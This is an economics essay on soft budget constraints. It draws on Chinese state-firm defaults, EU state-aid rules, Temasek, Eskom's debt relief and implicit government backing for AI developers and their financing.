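*The Real Effects of Implicit Government Guarantee* (2022) uses this default to test whether guarantees affect investment. After the default, state firms cut their annual investment by an average of 2.4 percent of the book value of their assets, relative to similar non-state firms. For a firm with assets of 10 billion yuan, that is 240 million yuan less investment a year. Buyers of new state-firm bonds also demanded stricter protection against default.

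The pattern of the cuts fits Kornai's theory well. They were concentrated among state firms that were short of finance, while firms that borrowed from large state banks were hardly affected. A firm whose bank still lends freely has no reason to worry about bondholders. The cuts were also larger in firms with severe agency problems, where managers were freer to pursue their own interests at the owners' expense. The theory predicts this too, since such managers were the most likely to have been building for the sake of size.

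This is the most direct evidence from China that expected rescue raises investment, and it is stronger than the Italian evidence in one respect. One company's default gives little information about another company's projects, so it is easier to attribute the change in investment to the guarantee. However, if falling demand in 2015 hit state firms harder than private firms, state firms would have cut investment anyway, and matching similar firms only partly removes this problem. Firms that suddenly find it harder to borrow may also cancel good projects, not just bad ones. The larger cuts among poorly supervised firms suggest, but do not prove, that many of the cancelled projects were bad.

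### Yongcheng Coal

A few defaults after 2015 did not end the belief in government guarantees. Investors could still believe that a government would save its large, highly rated firms, or that only poor provinces would let firms fail. The default of Yongcheng Coal and Electricity, a mining company owned by the province of Henan, challenged both beliefs.

On 10 November 2020, Yongcheng failed to repay a short-term bond worth 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). Caixin's *Default by Henan Coal Mining Company Sends Tremors Across China* (2020) reports that a Chinese agency had given the company the highest credit rating only a month earlier. Panic selling drove its bond prices down by as much as 93 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *China debt defaults stoke unease about 'broader market contagion'*.

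After the default, other state firms soon had trouble borrowing. Coal companies in the provinces of Shanxi and Hebei cancelled bond issues or tried to raise less. In Henan itself, state firms cancelled four issues worth 3.1 billion yuan in November, including one by a transport company, according to Caixin's *State Firms Jettison Bond Issuance Plans After Peer's Shocking Default* (2020). The default also affected companies that borrow on behalf of local governments in other provinces.

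*The Implicit Government Guarantee as a Spillover Channel* (Li and Zhang, 2024) explains how a coal mine's default can affect a transport company whose ability to repay hasn't changed. In the paper's model, investors can't tell whether a default is an isolated event or the result of a new policy, so they reassess every government guarantee.

Suppose investors initially see a 10 percent chance that the government has stopped rescuing top-rated state firms. They think such a default has a 40 percent chance of happening if the policy has changed and a 2 percent chance if it has not. After seeing the default, they should put the chance of a new policy at

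0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 69 percent.

One default has thus persuaded them that the policy has probably changed, even though it involved only one firm and nobody announced anything.

Firms that are unlikely to need rescue should suffer less from this change of opinion than firms that depend on rescue. Li and Zhang present the Yongcheng default as evidence for their model. Bond sales by weak state firms did suffer after the default, according to a broker's report cited by the South China Morning Post, but so did sales by unrelated companies in Henan.

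A harder budget constraint should make borrowing more difficult for the firms most likely to need rescue. A fall in bond sales does not reliably show that the constraint has hardened, because lenders in a panic also turn away sound firms, and a firm that postpones a bond sale for a month may still build the same factory later.

It is also unclear how far the government intended to teach investors a lesson. *East China SOE Bond Default Rocks Markets* (Zhou and Di 2020) reports that within three days of the default, Yongcheng had paid 32.4 million yuan in interest and was raising money to repay the principal. Caixin's *Interbank Regulator Finds Signs of Illegal Behavior at SOE* (2020) reports that two weeks after the default, a body that oversees the interbank bond market announced it had found signs of illegal activity at the company. Investors who blamed the default on misconduct had less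 reason to expect defaults elsewhere.

MacroPolo (2020), a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, thought it was too early to say that the implicit guarantee had ended. Many local governments were already too indebted to save their firms, so some of the year's defaults were unsurprising. Yongcheng's default was a shock because Henan's finances were relatively sound. In the refinancing model, this means that the other provinces could no longer afford a second payment, while Henan apparently chose not to make one. Investors can learn much about a government's willingness to refuse a second payment only when it could have afforded one.

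State firms have kept their access to credit even after a few defaults. Rosen and colleagues put state firms' share of all bond issuance in China at 85 percent. Lenders may still expect rescues, or large state firms may simply borrow more than others.

### Do state firms stabilize the economy?

Qi and colleagues defend investment that looks unprofitable by arguing that state firms keep spending when private firms stop. In a crisis, private companies postpone projects because they can't predict demand, which makes the slump worse. Using data on listed companies, Qi and colleagues found that Chinese state firms invested against this trend when private investment collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also cite earlier research in which provinces with a larger share of state investment had more stable economies.

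This is a serious argument because a slump lowers a project's cost to society. Suppose a project costs 100 million yuan, including 30 million in builders' wages, and produces benefits worth 85 million. Normally it loses 15 million. But if the builders would otherwise have no work, hiring them takes nothing away from other projects. The cost to society is then closer to 70 million, and the project gains about 15 million.

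The benefit shrinks when construction outlasts the slump. If construction takes four years and the slump lasts one, only about a quarter of the builders' time is free in this sense, so the project costs society 92.5 million and loses 7.5 million. A government that wants to fight recessions this way needs projects it can finish quickly, or ones that would be worth building anyway.

Stabilization can justify some of the investment of 2009 and 2020, but it explains little of the long-run gap in returns. Among listed firms, the gap opened between 2002 and 2008, when the Chinese economy was mostly booming and needed little extra spending. Stabilization would also require state firms to invest less in good years. Qi and colleagues cite research describing state firms' investment as biased towards expansion, especially in recessions. If firms expand in bad years without holding back in good ones,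 they will end up with too much capacity.

State firms can also be useful in an emergency in ways their profits don't reflect. At the end of January 2020, Chinese factories could meet only 15 percent of demand for protective medical suits. The government coordinated state and private producers and bought all their output through a national stockpile run by two state-owned companies. According to Qi and colleagues, this ended the shortage in less than three weeks. But the extra suits came mostly from factories that switched from other products, so the episode is a better argument for the government's ability to coordinate firms than for building spare factories.

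### Public tasks

State firms may also earn less because they carry policy burdens. A power company that has to connect remote villages needs more cables and pylons per customer, and the government may keep its prices low.

Jurzyk and Ruane's results by industry partly support this explanation. The productivity gap between state and private firms was especially large in utilities and transport, where public duties are common. It was smaller in information technology and medicines, and absent in food and drink manufacturing. But it was also especially large in steel, where firms rarely have to serve customers at a loss.

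Steelworks may instead have to keep surplus workers. Surplus workers would lower value added per worker, but in listed state firms it was only about 6 percent lower than in private firms, so they were probably not the main burden. Surplus labour seems to have mattered more in the firms that Li and Liang studied, before the mass layoffs of the late 1990s, while by the 2000s the main difference between state and private firms was surplus capital.

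Concern about jobs can still affect where this capital goes. Jurzyk and Ruane cite research finding that chairmen of state-owned business groups moved capital to prop up units in areas of high unemployment. Because such groups rescue their own subsidiaries, even a profitable group may contain units with soft budget constraints. Huang describes a similar practice at a higher level, where the state's asset regulator used profits from stronger firms to protect loss-making ones.

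Jurzyk and Ruane also compared firms with themselves under different owners. Of the listed companies, 307 moved between state and private ownership, mostly keeping the same plants and customers. Their productivity was about 16 percent lower under state ownership, compared with 27 percent in the main comparison. More than half the gap therefore remains after removing differences between firms that never change, such as a permanent duty to serve a remote region. The remaining gap could still include burdens that the state lifted when it sold a firm. The state also tended to sell firms that were doing badly, and some of them might have recovered under any owner.

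Adjusting for size and age also reduces the gap to about 16 percent. State firms are larger and older, and large listed firms in China tend to be less productive whoever owns them. But size is not a separate explanation if large firms are less productive because lenders think the government would never let them fail.

Public duties probably explain a good deal of the gap in capital productivity in utilities and transport, but much less of it elsewhere. Cheap credit could explain about half of the overall gap. These shares can't be added together, because a firm with public duties may get cheap credit as compensation for them.

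### Excess capacity in private firms

Private Chinese firms have also built too much capacity. They make most of China's solar panels and many of its electric cars, and both industries have more factories than they can profitably use. In 2025 the government began a campaign against "involution", its term for the destructive price wars that result.

Firms can overinvest even when they don't expect a bailout. If ten companies each build enough factories to supply a fifth of a growing market, the industry ends up with twice the capacity it needs, though each may have reasonably hoped to win that share. Local governments can offer private firms cheap land and loans, so some of these firms may have soft budget constraints too.

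Excess capacity in an industry therefore does not show that its firms expected to be rescued, and it can occur without state ownership. But this objection does not explain why state firms earn less than private firms in the same industry, or why they cut investment after another state firm defaults. If private firms have also overinvested, comparing the two groups understates the waste in state firms, because the comparison measures only how much less productive state firms' capital is than private firms'.

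## What has hardened budget constraints

A government can try to curb overinvestment by announcing that it will no longer rescue its firms, but managers will not believe it while the state still gains more from finishing a poor project than from closing it. The announcement becomes credible only if the state's incentives change or the decision passes to someone with less reason to pay. Banking systems, markets and laws can do this, so hard budget constraints depend more on institutions than on announcements. Maskin and Xu argue that the renegotiation of firms' finances is intrinsically related to the close administrative relationship between firms and the centre, which suggests that a state will struggle to end the renegotiation while keeping that relationship.

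### Dispersed lenders

A profit-seeking bank with plenty of money may refinance a poor project, but Dewatripont and Maskin showed in 1995 that a small bank may be unable to. Suppose a bank has already spent 1 on a poor project with no liquidation value. If someone pays another 1 to finish it, the project returns 2.3 with probability a and nothing otherwise. The bank can raise a by monitoring it, for instance by checking the accounts and visiting the site, at a cost of 1.2a².

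A bank that can afford the second payment chooses a to maximize 2.3a − 1.2a², which gives a = 2.3/2.4, or about 0.96. The bank then earns about 1.10 after monitoring costs. This exceeds the second payment of 1, so the bank refinances, even though it loses about 0.9 on the project overall.

A small bank that has lent all its money needs an outside lender, who will demand repayment first. To break even, this lender must receive 1/a whenever the project succeeds. The bank keeps the remaining 2.3 − 1/a, and it monitors up to the point where this equals the marginal cost of monitoring:

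2.3 − 1/a = 2.4a.

No value of a solves this equation. If the outside lender expected the bank to monitor at 0.96, it would ask for a repayment of 1.04. The bank would then keep only 1.26 if the project succeeded and would cut its monitoring to 0.52, so the lender would get back about 0.55 on average. Asking for more would further weaken the bank's incentive to monitor. No repayment terms give the outside lender an expected return above about 0.55, so nobody refinances, and managers with poor projects have no reason to apply.

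The result depends on the outside lender being unable to monitor the project. If it could monitor the project as well as the bank can, it could buy the whole project for up to 0.10 and finish it without losing money. Dispersed lending also fails to harden the constraint if the state provides the second payment, since a state does not have to insist on repayment.

Dewatripont and Maskin acknowledge that decentralized credit can also discourage profitable long-term projects. Suppose a slow project needs two payments of 1 and returns 3.25 with probability a, which depends on monitoring. A large bank would monitor fully (a = 1) and earn 2.05 after monitoring costs, for a profit of 0.05. A small bank that had to share the return with an outside lender would monitor less (a of about 0.88) and recover only 0.93 of its own payment of 1, so it would not fund the project.

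### Competition among firms

Segal's monopolist would earn 2 by investing, but it does better by not investing and receiving a subsidy. The government would be willing to pay 12 to keep the product available, and the subsidy is half of that, 6, which leaves the firm with 3. If a rival could supply part of the product, the government would be willing to pay only a smaller amount, v, and the firm would get v/2 − 3 by not investing. This is more than 2 only if v is above 10, so the firm will invest if a rival can replace just over a sixth of the product's value.

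Competition may also reduce the profit from investing. If that profit fell from 2 to 1, the firm would keep neglecting the investment until v dropped below 8, which would require the rival to replace more than a third of the product's value.

A ministry can also compare competing firms to judge whether policy burdens explain a firm's losses. If five steelworks carry similar policy burdens and only one loses money, its manager can't easily blame the burdens. The other four lose sales when the ministry subsidizes the fifth, so they have a reason to object. But this works poorly when one ministry owns all five, because it may prefer to rescue the weakest with the profits of the rest.

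### Better uses for the money

Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland argued in a 1998 article on banks in transition economies that lenders refuse old borrowers more readily when they have good new ones. In the earlier example of a state with limited funds, closing a poor project added 0.4 to the state's losses and freed 1.4 for a new project worth only 0.32 on average, so the state kept funding the poor one. If the share of good projects rises from 60 percent to above about 65 percent, the new project is worth more than 0.4 and the state closes the poor one.

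Managers' expectations can also determine whether the constraint is soft or hard. If managers believed that the state would close poor projects, only those with good ones would apply. The 1.4 would then fund new projects worth 1.12 (1.4 × 0.8), far more than the 0.4 that closure costs, so the state would close poor projects, as managers expected. The constraint can therefore be soft or hard with the same 60 percent of good projects.

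A government's announcement that it will stop rescuing firms usually achieves nothing, but it can work when money is scarce. If it persuaded managers to stop expecting rescue, the government would have no reason to break its word. A state that can easily borrow more, however, will finish poor projects and fund new ones as well.

### Competition among regional governments

*Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint* (1998), by Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, applies similar reasoning to regions that compete for investors. Suppose a region has 100 million to spend. Rescuing a failing factory is worth 110 million to the region, while a new road is worth 90 million to its residents, so it rescues the factory. If the road would also attract a foreign carmaker worth 40 million to the region, it is worth 130 million, so the region builds the road and lets the factory fail.

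The carmaker would have built its plant somewhere in the country anyway, so for the country as a whole the road still costs 100 million and brings 90 million in benefits. Neighbouring regions have the same incentive, and if they all build roads, none gains an advantage. So competition among regions can harden firms' budget constraints while causing overinvestment in infrastructure.

China's local governments have competed for investors in this way, which may help explain some of the disappointing roads that Ansar and colleagues studied. It can't be the whole explanation, because transport projects in rich democracies did no better. The mechanism also requires the region's own budget constraint to be hard. If the central government covers regional deficits, a region can both build the road and rescue the factory.

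### European limits on state aid

A promise not to rescue a firm is more credible if a third party has the power and a reason to enforce it. The European Union gives this role to its executive, the European Commission. Since the 1957 Treaty of Rome, European law has banned, with exceptions, state aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member countries. Governments must normally get approval before they pay. If they don't, the Commission can order the firm to return the money with interest, and competitors can go to court.

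EU state aid rules allow state ownership. A government may put money into its own firm on terms that a private investor would accept, and it may pay for public services. In the Altmark judgment of 2003, the European Court of Justice held that payment for a public service is not aid if, among other conditions, the government sets the formula in advance and either chooses the provider by competitive tender or bases the payment on the costs of a typical well-run firm. This addresses the problem in Lin's theory, since a badly run firm can't get more money by blaming all its losses on its public duties.

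EU guidelines from 2014 normally limit emergency loans to failing firms to six months. The firm must then repay the loan, close, or produce a restructuring plan and pay part of its cost. A firm that has received such aid usually can't get more for ten years. This "one time, last time" principle is meant to prevent repeated rescues, which lead managers to expect help.

Italy's civil code made a sole shareholder liable for an insolvent company's debts, so lenders to firms wholly owned by the state had little reason to worry about repayment. In July 1993 the Italian foreign minister, Beniamino Andreatta, and the European competition commissioner, Karel Van Miert, agreed that Italy would reduce these firms' debts and end the state's unlimited liability. The agreement added to the pressure that had begun to harden Italian firms' budget constraints in the late 1980s.

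The Italian airline Alitalia shows how slowly enforcement can work. The government lent it €900 million in 2017 and €400 million in 2019. The Commission ruled the first loan illegal in September 2021 and the second in March 2023. Alitalia had stopped flying in October 2021, so there was little left to recover. The Commission decided that ITA, the new state airline that took over part of the business, did not have to repay the first loan. It also let the government put €1.35 billion into ITA because it judged that a private investor would have done the same. Lufthansa bought 41 percent of ITA in January 2025.

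European law probably made Alitalia's budget constraint harder than the Italian government would have made it alone. The law did not stop the government from keeping the airline operating for four years, and a manager has little to fear from a repayment order that arrives after the firm has collapsed. But the old company closed, and its successor was smaller and had to attract a private partner.

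The Commission also relaxes its limits when every government wants to rescue companies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it approved large rescues, including €6 billion in capital for Lufthansa. Because its main concern is fair competition, it may give little scrutiny to a wasteful project that takes no business from foreign rivals.

### Singapore's Temasek

Singapore relies on an owner that is supposed to behave like a commercial investor. Temasek, a holding company founded in 1974 and wholly owned by the finance minister, has large stakes in many of the country's main companies, including half of Singapore Airlines. Temasek (2026) states in its annual review that the government does not direct its investments and has no nominees on its board. Temasek has to judge each proposed investment against a cost of capital that rises with the investment's risk. The board needs the president's approval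 to draw on reserves that Temasek built up before the current government's term.

Temasek's policy is not to guarantee the debts of the companies it owns, but it can still rescue them. In March 2020, when the pandemic grounded most flights, Singapore Airlines secured up to S$19 billion ($13 billion) of funding. Temasek agreed to underwrite up to S$15 billion of this by buying any shares and convertible bonds that other investors did not take (The Star, *Singapore Airlines secures $13 billion to survive coronavirus and grow after*, 2020). That June, the airline's chief executive said the share issue had "secured the company's future" (Singapore Airlines, 2020).

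The same month, Temasek backed a S$2.1 billion share issue by Sembcorp Marine, a loss-making builder of oil rigs (Daga and Aravindan, 2020, *Temasek Supports Sembcorp Marine's $1.5B Rights Issue*). Sembcorp Marine asked its shareholders for another S$1.5 billion in 2021.

The airline's rescue is weak evidence of a soft budget constraint, because few managers could have planned their spending around a pandemic. The rig builder's rescue may be stronger evidence, since the company had been losing money in a long industry downturn and needed help twice. But in both cases Temasek got shares or bonds in return, and other shareholders could buy on the same terms.

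Temasek's results don't suggest widespread overinvestment. Temasek (2026) reported that its portfolio was worth S$518 billion ($401 billion) at the end of March 2026. The portfolio had returned 7.1 percent a year over ten years and 6.8 percent over 20, but only 4.6 percent over the last five because of losses in China. Over ten years, its Singapore-based companies returned 8.1 percent a year, compared with 7.6 percent for its direct investments elsewhere. If Temasek had invested heavily in weak domestic firms, we would expect the domestic figure to be lower. But a few big successes, such as the bank DBS, could hide poor investments in smaller companies.

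Temasek had about S$50 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a lack of money doesn't explain what disciplines its companies. Berglöf and Roland's mechanism fits better because money for a failing shipyard had attractive alternative uses. Temasek invested S$51 billion in the year to March 2026 and could choose among projects around the world. Many of its companies also compete in international markets, where Singapore's government can't protect them.

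These conditions are hard to copy. A South African presidential committee recommended a similar holding company in 2013, and the legal scholar Tebello Thabane has examined the idea's potential benefits and risks. If most of a holding company's firms lose money, it has no profits to invest elsewhere, and ministers can still order rescues even when ownership is separate from policy on paper.

### Eskom's debt relief

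Eskom, the state company that supplies most of South Africa's electricity, borrowed heavily to build two giant coal plants, Medupi and Kusile, which opened years late and far over budget. By 2023 it owed R423 billion. The government offered relief of R254 billion (about $14 billion) to cover R168 billion in loan repayments and R86 billion in interest, according to Treasury slides in the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Eskom Debt Relief Bill Presentation to SeCOA* (2023).

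Eskom's managers had good reason to expect help. In 2019, South Africa's government had already promised the company R230 billion over ten years. The Treasury later told parliament that this was not enough, according to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group. A parliamentary committee doubted that Eskom would meet the new conditions because it had failed to meet those of earlier bailouts.

The Treasury lent Eskom the money and would convert the loans into shares if Eskom met certain conditions, including limits on pay rises and on how it could spend the proceeds of asset sales. The Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Presentation on Eskom Debt Relief Amendment Bill* (2023) describes a later amendment that added interest, at a rate that would rise if Eskom broke the conditions, and let the finance minister reduce the payments.

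The minister used this power when Eskom failed to sell its finance subsidiary on time. The government cut the relief by R2 billion in each of two years, according to Daily Investor's *Treasury cuts Eskom bailout package by R2 billion a year*. In 2025 the government also replaced a final R70 billion debt takeover with R50 billion in loans. This brought the total down to R230 billion, R24 billion less than planned, according to Polity's *Govt advanced R4bn less than projected in debt relief to Eskom* (2025).

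Only R4 billion of that reduction, or 1.6 percent of the original package, was a penalty. The other R20 billion reflected Eskom's better finances. A small penalty is at least credible. Eskom would have had reason to doubt a threat to withhold a whole year's payment, because doing so could have led to a default and more power cuts, which the government wanted to avoid even more than Eskom did.

Eskom's performance has improved greatly since then. The table combines figures from Bloomberg's *Eskom Posts First Profit in Eight Years, Seeks to Raise Debt* (2025), SAnews' *Eskom records second year in the green* (2026) and Daba Finance's *South Africa* (2026).

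| Year to March | Days with power cuts | Profit or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 329 | −R55 billion |
| 2025 | 13 | R14.0 billion (restated) |
| 2026 | 4 | R30.3 billion |

Eskom made a profit of R24.8 billion in the six months to September 2026, 5 percent more than a year earlier, and its debt fell to R312.9 billion, according to SAnews' *Eskom posts 5% profit increase for six months ending September* (2026). The government had converted R80 billion of its loans to Eskom into shares.

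Eskom's finance chief credits the relief with freeing cash to repair power stations. In the year to March 2026, Eskom also benefited from spending R10.6 billion less on diesel generators and from a 12.7 percent rise in its average price. Analysts cited in The Citizen's *High municipal debt, declining sales* (2026) warn that hard-pressed households and businesses paid for much of the recovery. Kornai, Maskin and Roland also classify higher official prices as a form of support, although an increase may simply bring prices closer to costs.

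Customers are now limiting Eskom's ability to recover its losses through higher prices. Its sales fell by 6.2 percent in the year to March 2026, partly because homes and businesses installed their own generators. A monopoly can recover its losses this way when customers have no alternative, but each price rise now gives more of Eskom's customers a reason to buy solar panels.

It is too early to say that Eskom's constraint has become hard. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that in 2025 its auditors saw material uncertainty about its ability to continue operating, partly because it depended on government support. Eskom then planned to borrow without government help within two years. In May 2026 the rating agency Moody's still rated its government-guaranteed notes three grades above its ordinary debt.

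Eskom also plans to invest R343 billion over five years, although its sales are falling and it expects up to 5 gigawatts of surplus capacity. Some will go to the power grid and renewable energy, where South Africa may need more investment, so the plan is not evidence of overinvestment. The returns on this investment will be a better test of Eskom's discipline than the company's profits.

Eskom has also become a reluctant rescuer of the towns that buy its electricity. They owed it R94.6 billion in March 2025 and R119.9 billion by June 2026, more than half of what the government agreed to lend Eskom. Local governments have little reason to fear being cut off, because that would also punish residents who have paid their bills.

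### The costs of refusing

A hard budget constraint can cause underinvestment, especially in a firm with large existing debts. Suppose a power station needs repairs that cost R10 billion and would earn Eskom an extra R15 billion. If R8 billion of the extra income went to existing lenders, Eskom would keep only R7 billion and would not make the repairs. Economists call this debt overhang. Cancelling some of the debt could leave even the lenders better off, because they get nothing extra if the repairs never happen.

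The public can lose far more than the firm or its lenders. If the same repairs would also prevent power cuts that would cost customers R40 billion, the country would lose R45 billion (15 + 40 − 10) by leaving the station broken. A firm that must cover its costs from its own income has no financial reason to consider most of that loss.

Eskom's chief executive cites an estimate by South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research that power cuts cost the economy up to R2.8 trillion in 2023 and R481 billion in 2024. The first figure seems too high, since it equals about 40 percent of the country's annual GDP. But even a tenth of it, R280 billion, would exceed the R254 billion relief package. The package also mostly transferred debt from Eskom to the state, so its cost to society was much smaller than its face value.

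Other public services face the same danger. A hospital with a hard budget constraint may close a ward that patients need if the government does not pay enough to keep it open.

### When a rescue is justified

A rescue is worthwhile if it saves more than it leads other organizations to waste. In the refinancing example, finishing a poor project is worth 0.4 more than closing it, and each new poor project that managers start because they expect rescue loses 0.4. Rescuing one project therefore does more harm than good if it leads managers to start more than one new poor project.

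By this test, the 2023 relief for Eskom was probably justified. South Africa had no other company that could quickly replace Eskom, and few of its firms could do as much damage by failing. Transnet, which runs the state's ports and freight railways, is one of those few, and it received a R47 billion government guarantee in December 2023. Transnet had serious problems of its own, so the guarantee does not show that Eskom's relief had made Transnet's managers careless, but they had certainly seen the government rescue Eskom.

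The harm a rescue does also depends on what caused the trouble. Rescuing an airline from a pandemic may lead managers to keep too little money in reserve, but rescuing a company from its own cost overruns is more harmful because other managers can copy the behaviour that led to the rescue.

A government can limit the damage by saving the service without protecting everyone who caused the losses. It can replace the managers, reduce the value of the owners' shares and make lenders accept less than they are owed. When the state is the owner, taxpayers bear the shareholders' loss, so how the government treats managers and lenders matters most.

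South Africa's rescue of Eskom was weakest in its treatment of lenders. The government's loans helped Eskom repay them in full, including those who had financed two badly overrunning power stations. The state had already guaranteed much of the debt, so it would have had to pay many of these lenders anyway, and forcing losses on the others might have raised its own borrowing costs. But because the lenders lost nothing, they have little reason to examine Eskom's next project more carefully unless the government stops guaranteeing the company's debt.

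## Public backing for AI developers

The government guaranteed much of Eskom's debt in writing. Lenders to companies that train and supply AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, generally have no written guarantee, so any government protection they count on is implicit. People still run most of these companies, but an AI-run organization would depend on their models and might ask them for help. It therefore matters whether the developers can themselves expect a government rescue.

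### The "backstop" remark of November 2025

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". According to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*, the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she replied, "Exactly." Wingrove reported in *Trump administration rules out AI backstop amid OpenAI uproar* that OpenAI had by then committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips and was not yet profitable.

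In a podcast released the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government the "insurer of last resort". That remark is more ambiguous, since it could also refer to disasters caused by AI.

Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* that Friar soon corrected herself on LinkedIn, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", reasoning that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace one that failed. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

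The episode is weaker evidence of an expected rescue than the uproar suggested. Friar evidently thought a guarantee would be useful, but a company whose lenders already counted on a rescue would have little need for a formal guarantee. Sacks could not make his refusal credible just by announcing it. His reason for refusing is more convincing, because the government would gain less from rescuing a company that has competitors.

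### What governments have given

By December 2026 the US government was supporting the AI industry in many ways. The table draws on three critical accounts: the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, Zhu's blog post *Whether or Not It Crashes, the Bill Has Your Name on It* (2026), and Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's opinion article *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026).

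| Form of support | US examples |
|---|---|
| Equity | A stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, in exchange for grant money |
| Loans | $1 billion towards restarting a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres |
| Tax relief | Credits and other tax subsidies for data centres |
| Purchases | Defence contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars each |
| Regulation | Federal land for data centres, faster energy permits, and an exemption for some data-centre debt from securities rules |

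Most public backing for AI developers is ordinary subsidy or procurement. As with the railway's rural line, a payment for a service becomes a rescue only when it grows to cover the recipient's losses. A defence contract would become a rescue if the Defense Department raised the price because a developer couldn't repay its lenders.

The government's purchase of a stake in Intel comes closest to a rescue, because the company was struggling at the time. Intel is a chipmaker rather than a leading model developer, but managers elsewhere in the industry will have noticed the government's support.

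Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer define bailouts more broadly. They borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation. They call a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 a covert bailout, though they accept that it doesn't explicitly commit taxpayers' money. Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, similarly told a Senate committee in June 2026 that a bailout was "arguably already underway".

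Faster permits help sound and failing companies alike, so they don't soften a budget constraint in Kornai's sense. They can still encourage overinvestment if they hide part of a project's cost, for instance by making households pay for new power lines. The exemption for data-centre debt may matter more in the long run. It makes the debt easier to package and sell to many investors, which lowers borrowing costs now. In a crash, it would also spread the losses more widely, giving a future government more reason to step in.

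Public ownership of the leading companies has been discussed but not carried out. In July 2026 Altman floated a plan for leading AI companies to give the US government 5 percent of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). On 24 November President Trump said he had considered public ownership of part of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Nvidia had received no proposal, according to *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company had just earned $64.9 billion in one quarter, so a government purchase of its shares would not be a rescue.

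A small stake would also give the government little financial reason to pay for a rescue. If a rescue cost $100 billion and preserved shares worth $400 billion, a government with a 5 percent stake would save only $20 billion of its own shares. Officials who had praised the investment might still want to avoid the embarrassment of losing it.

In China, local governments have bought shares in AI developers. Reuters reported in March 2025 that state-owned investors from the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai had put more than 1.5 billion yuan (about $200 million) into Zhipu, a developer in Beijing. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount partly compensates developers for the policy burden of using them.

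If Lin's theory is right, that burden could make a later rescue more likely, because a developer that loses money can blame Chinese chips and officials can't easily check whether the chips were the cause. But the guarantee long assumed by Chinese lenders is for state-owned firms, and Alibaba and several other leading developers are private. A city that owns a few percent of a company has no obligation to save it.

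### Nvidia as a private rescuer

OpenAI's large guarantee comes from a supplier. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had reportedly cut the sum from $250 billion. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion in total, but it had paid nothing by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

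Kress said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia can therefore avoid paying for a project that stalls early, but it may have to pay for one that stalls after building has started, when stopping wastes the most money.

This arrangement resembles insurance more than a soft budget constraint, since Nvidia's support has a ceiling and OpenAI gives something in return. OpenAI's budget constraint would be soft if OpenAI expected Nvidia to pay beyond the ceiling to protect Nvidia's own future sales.

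A project that needs a supplier's guarantee can still be worth building. Suppose a campus costs its owner 100, including 50 for chips that cost Nvidia 20 to make, and will be worth 80. The owner would lose 20, so the campus won't be built without help. If Nvidia covers that loss, it still keeps 10 of its 30 profit on the chips. Society also gains 10, because the campus is worth 80 and uses resources worth 70 (20 for the chips and 50 for everything else). Society would not gain if other customers would have bought the same chips at full price, but then Nvidia would have no reason to offer the guarantee. The danger is that Nvidia overestimates what the campus will be worth.

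### The fall in AI shares

AI companies' share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*

After the fall, many opponents of a bailout warned about one, but no company publicly asked for one. The headline of Mark (2026), in *Tech Stocks Crash*, claims that "AI giants" now want a government bailout, but the article cites only commentators who think they might. The People United's campaign letter, *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, points out that OpenAI had written to the White House asking for tax credits and loans. OpenAI sent a letter of that kind in October 2025, a year before the fall. Companies could have asked privately, so the absence of a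 public request is only weak evidence that they sought nothing.

The government's own statements offered reassurance about the industry rather than financial support. On 21 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). An official preparing the public for a rescue would more likely have stressed those risks.

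*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September Bessent had also refused to let the government act as a "liability shield" for AI companies. On 12 November, however, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see this as protection for developers, while the White House presented it as an update to ageing rules. A developer could reasonably conclude from the two statements that the government may make exceptions even after a firm refusal, although neither statement concerned unpaid debts.

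### Would a government let a developer fail?

Sacks's argument about competitors is strongest when one developer fails and the rest are healthy, because the state can then refuse a rescue more easily. Suppose a failing developer's data centres would be worth 50 to the country if the state refinanced them, net of the new money. If rivals are growing and would pay 70 for the buildings and chips, the state does better to let them buy. But if every developer is in trouble and the best offer is 20, the state prefers to refinance.

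Public backing could encourage AI developers to take the same risks as one another, because a government is more likely to rescue a developer if its rivals fail at the same time. Economists who study banks call this problem "too many to fail".

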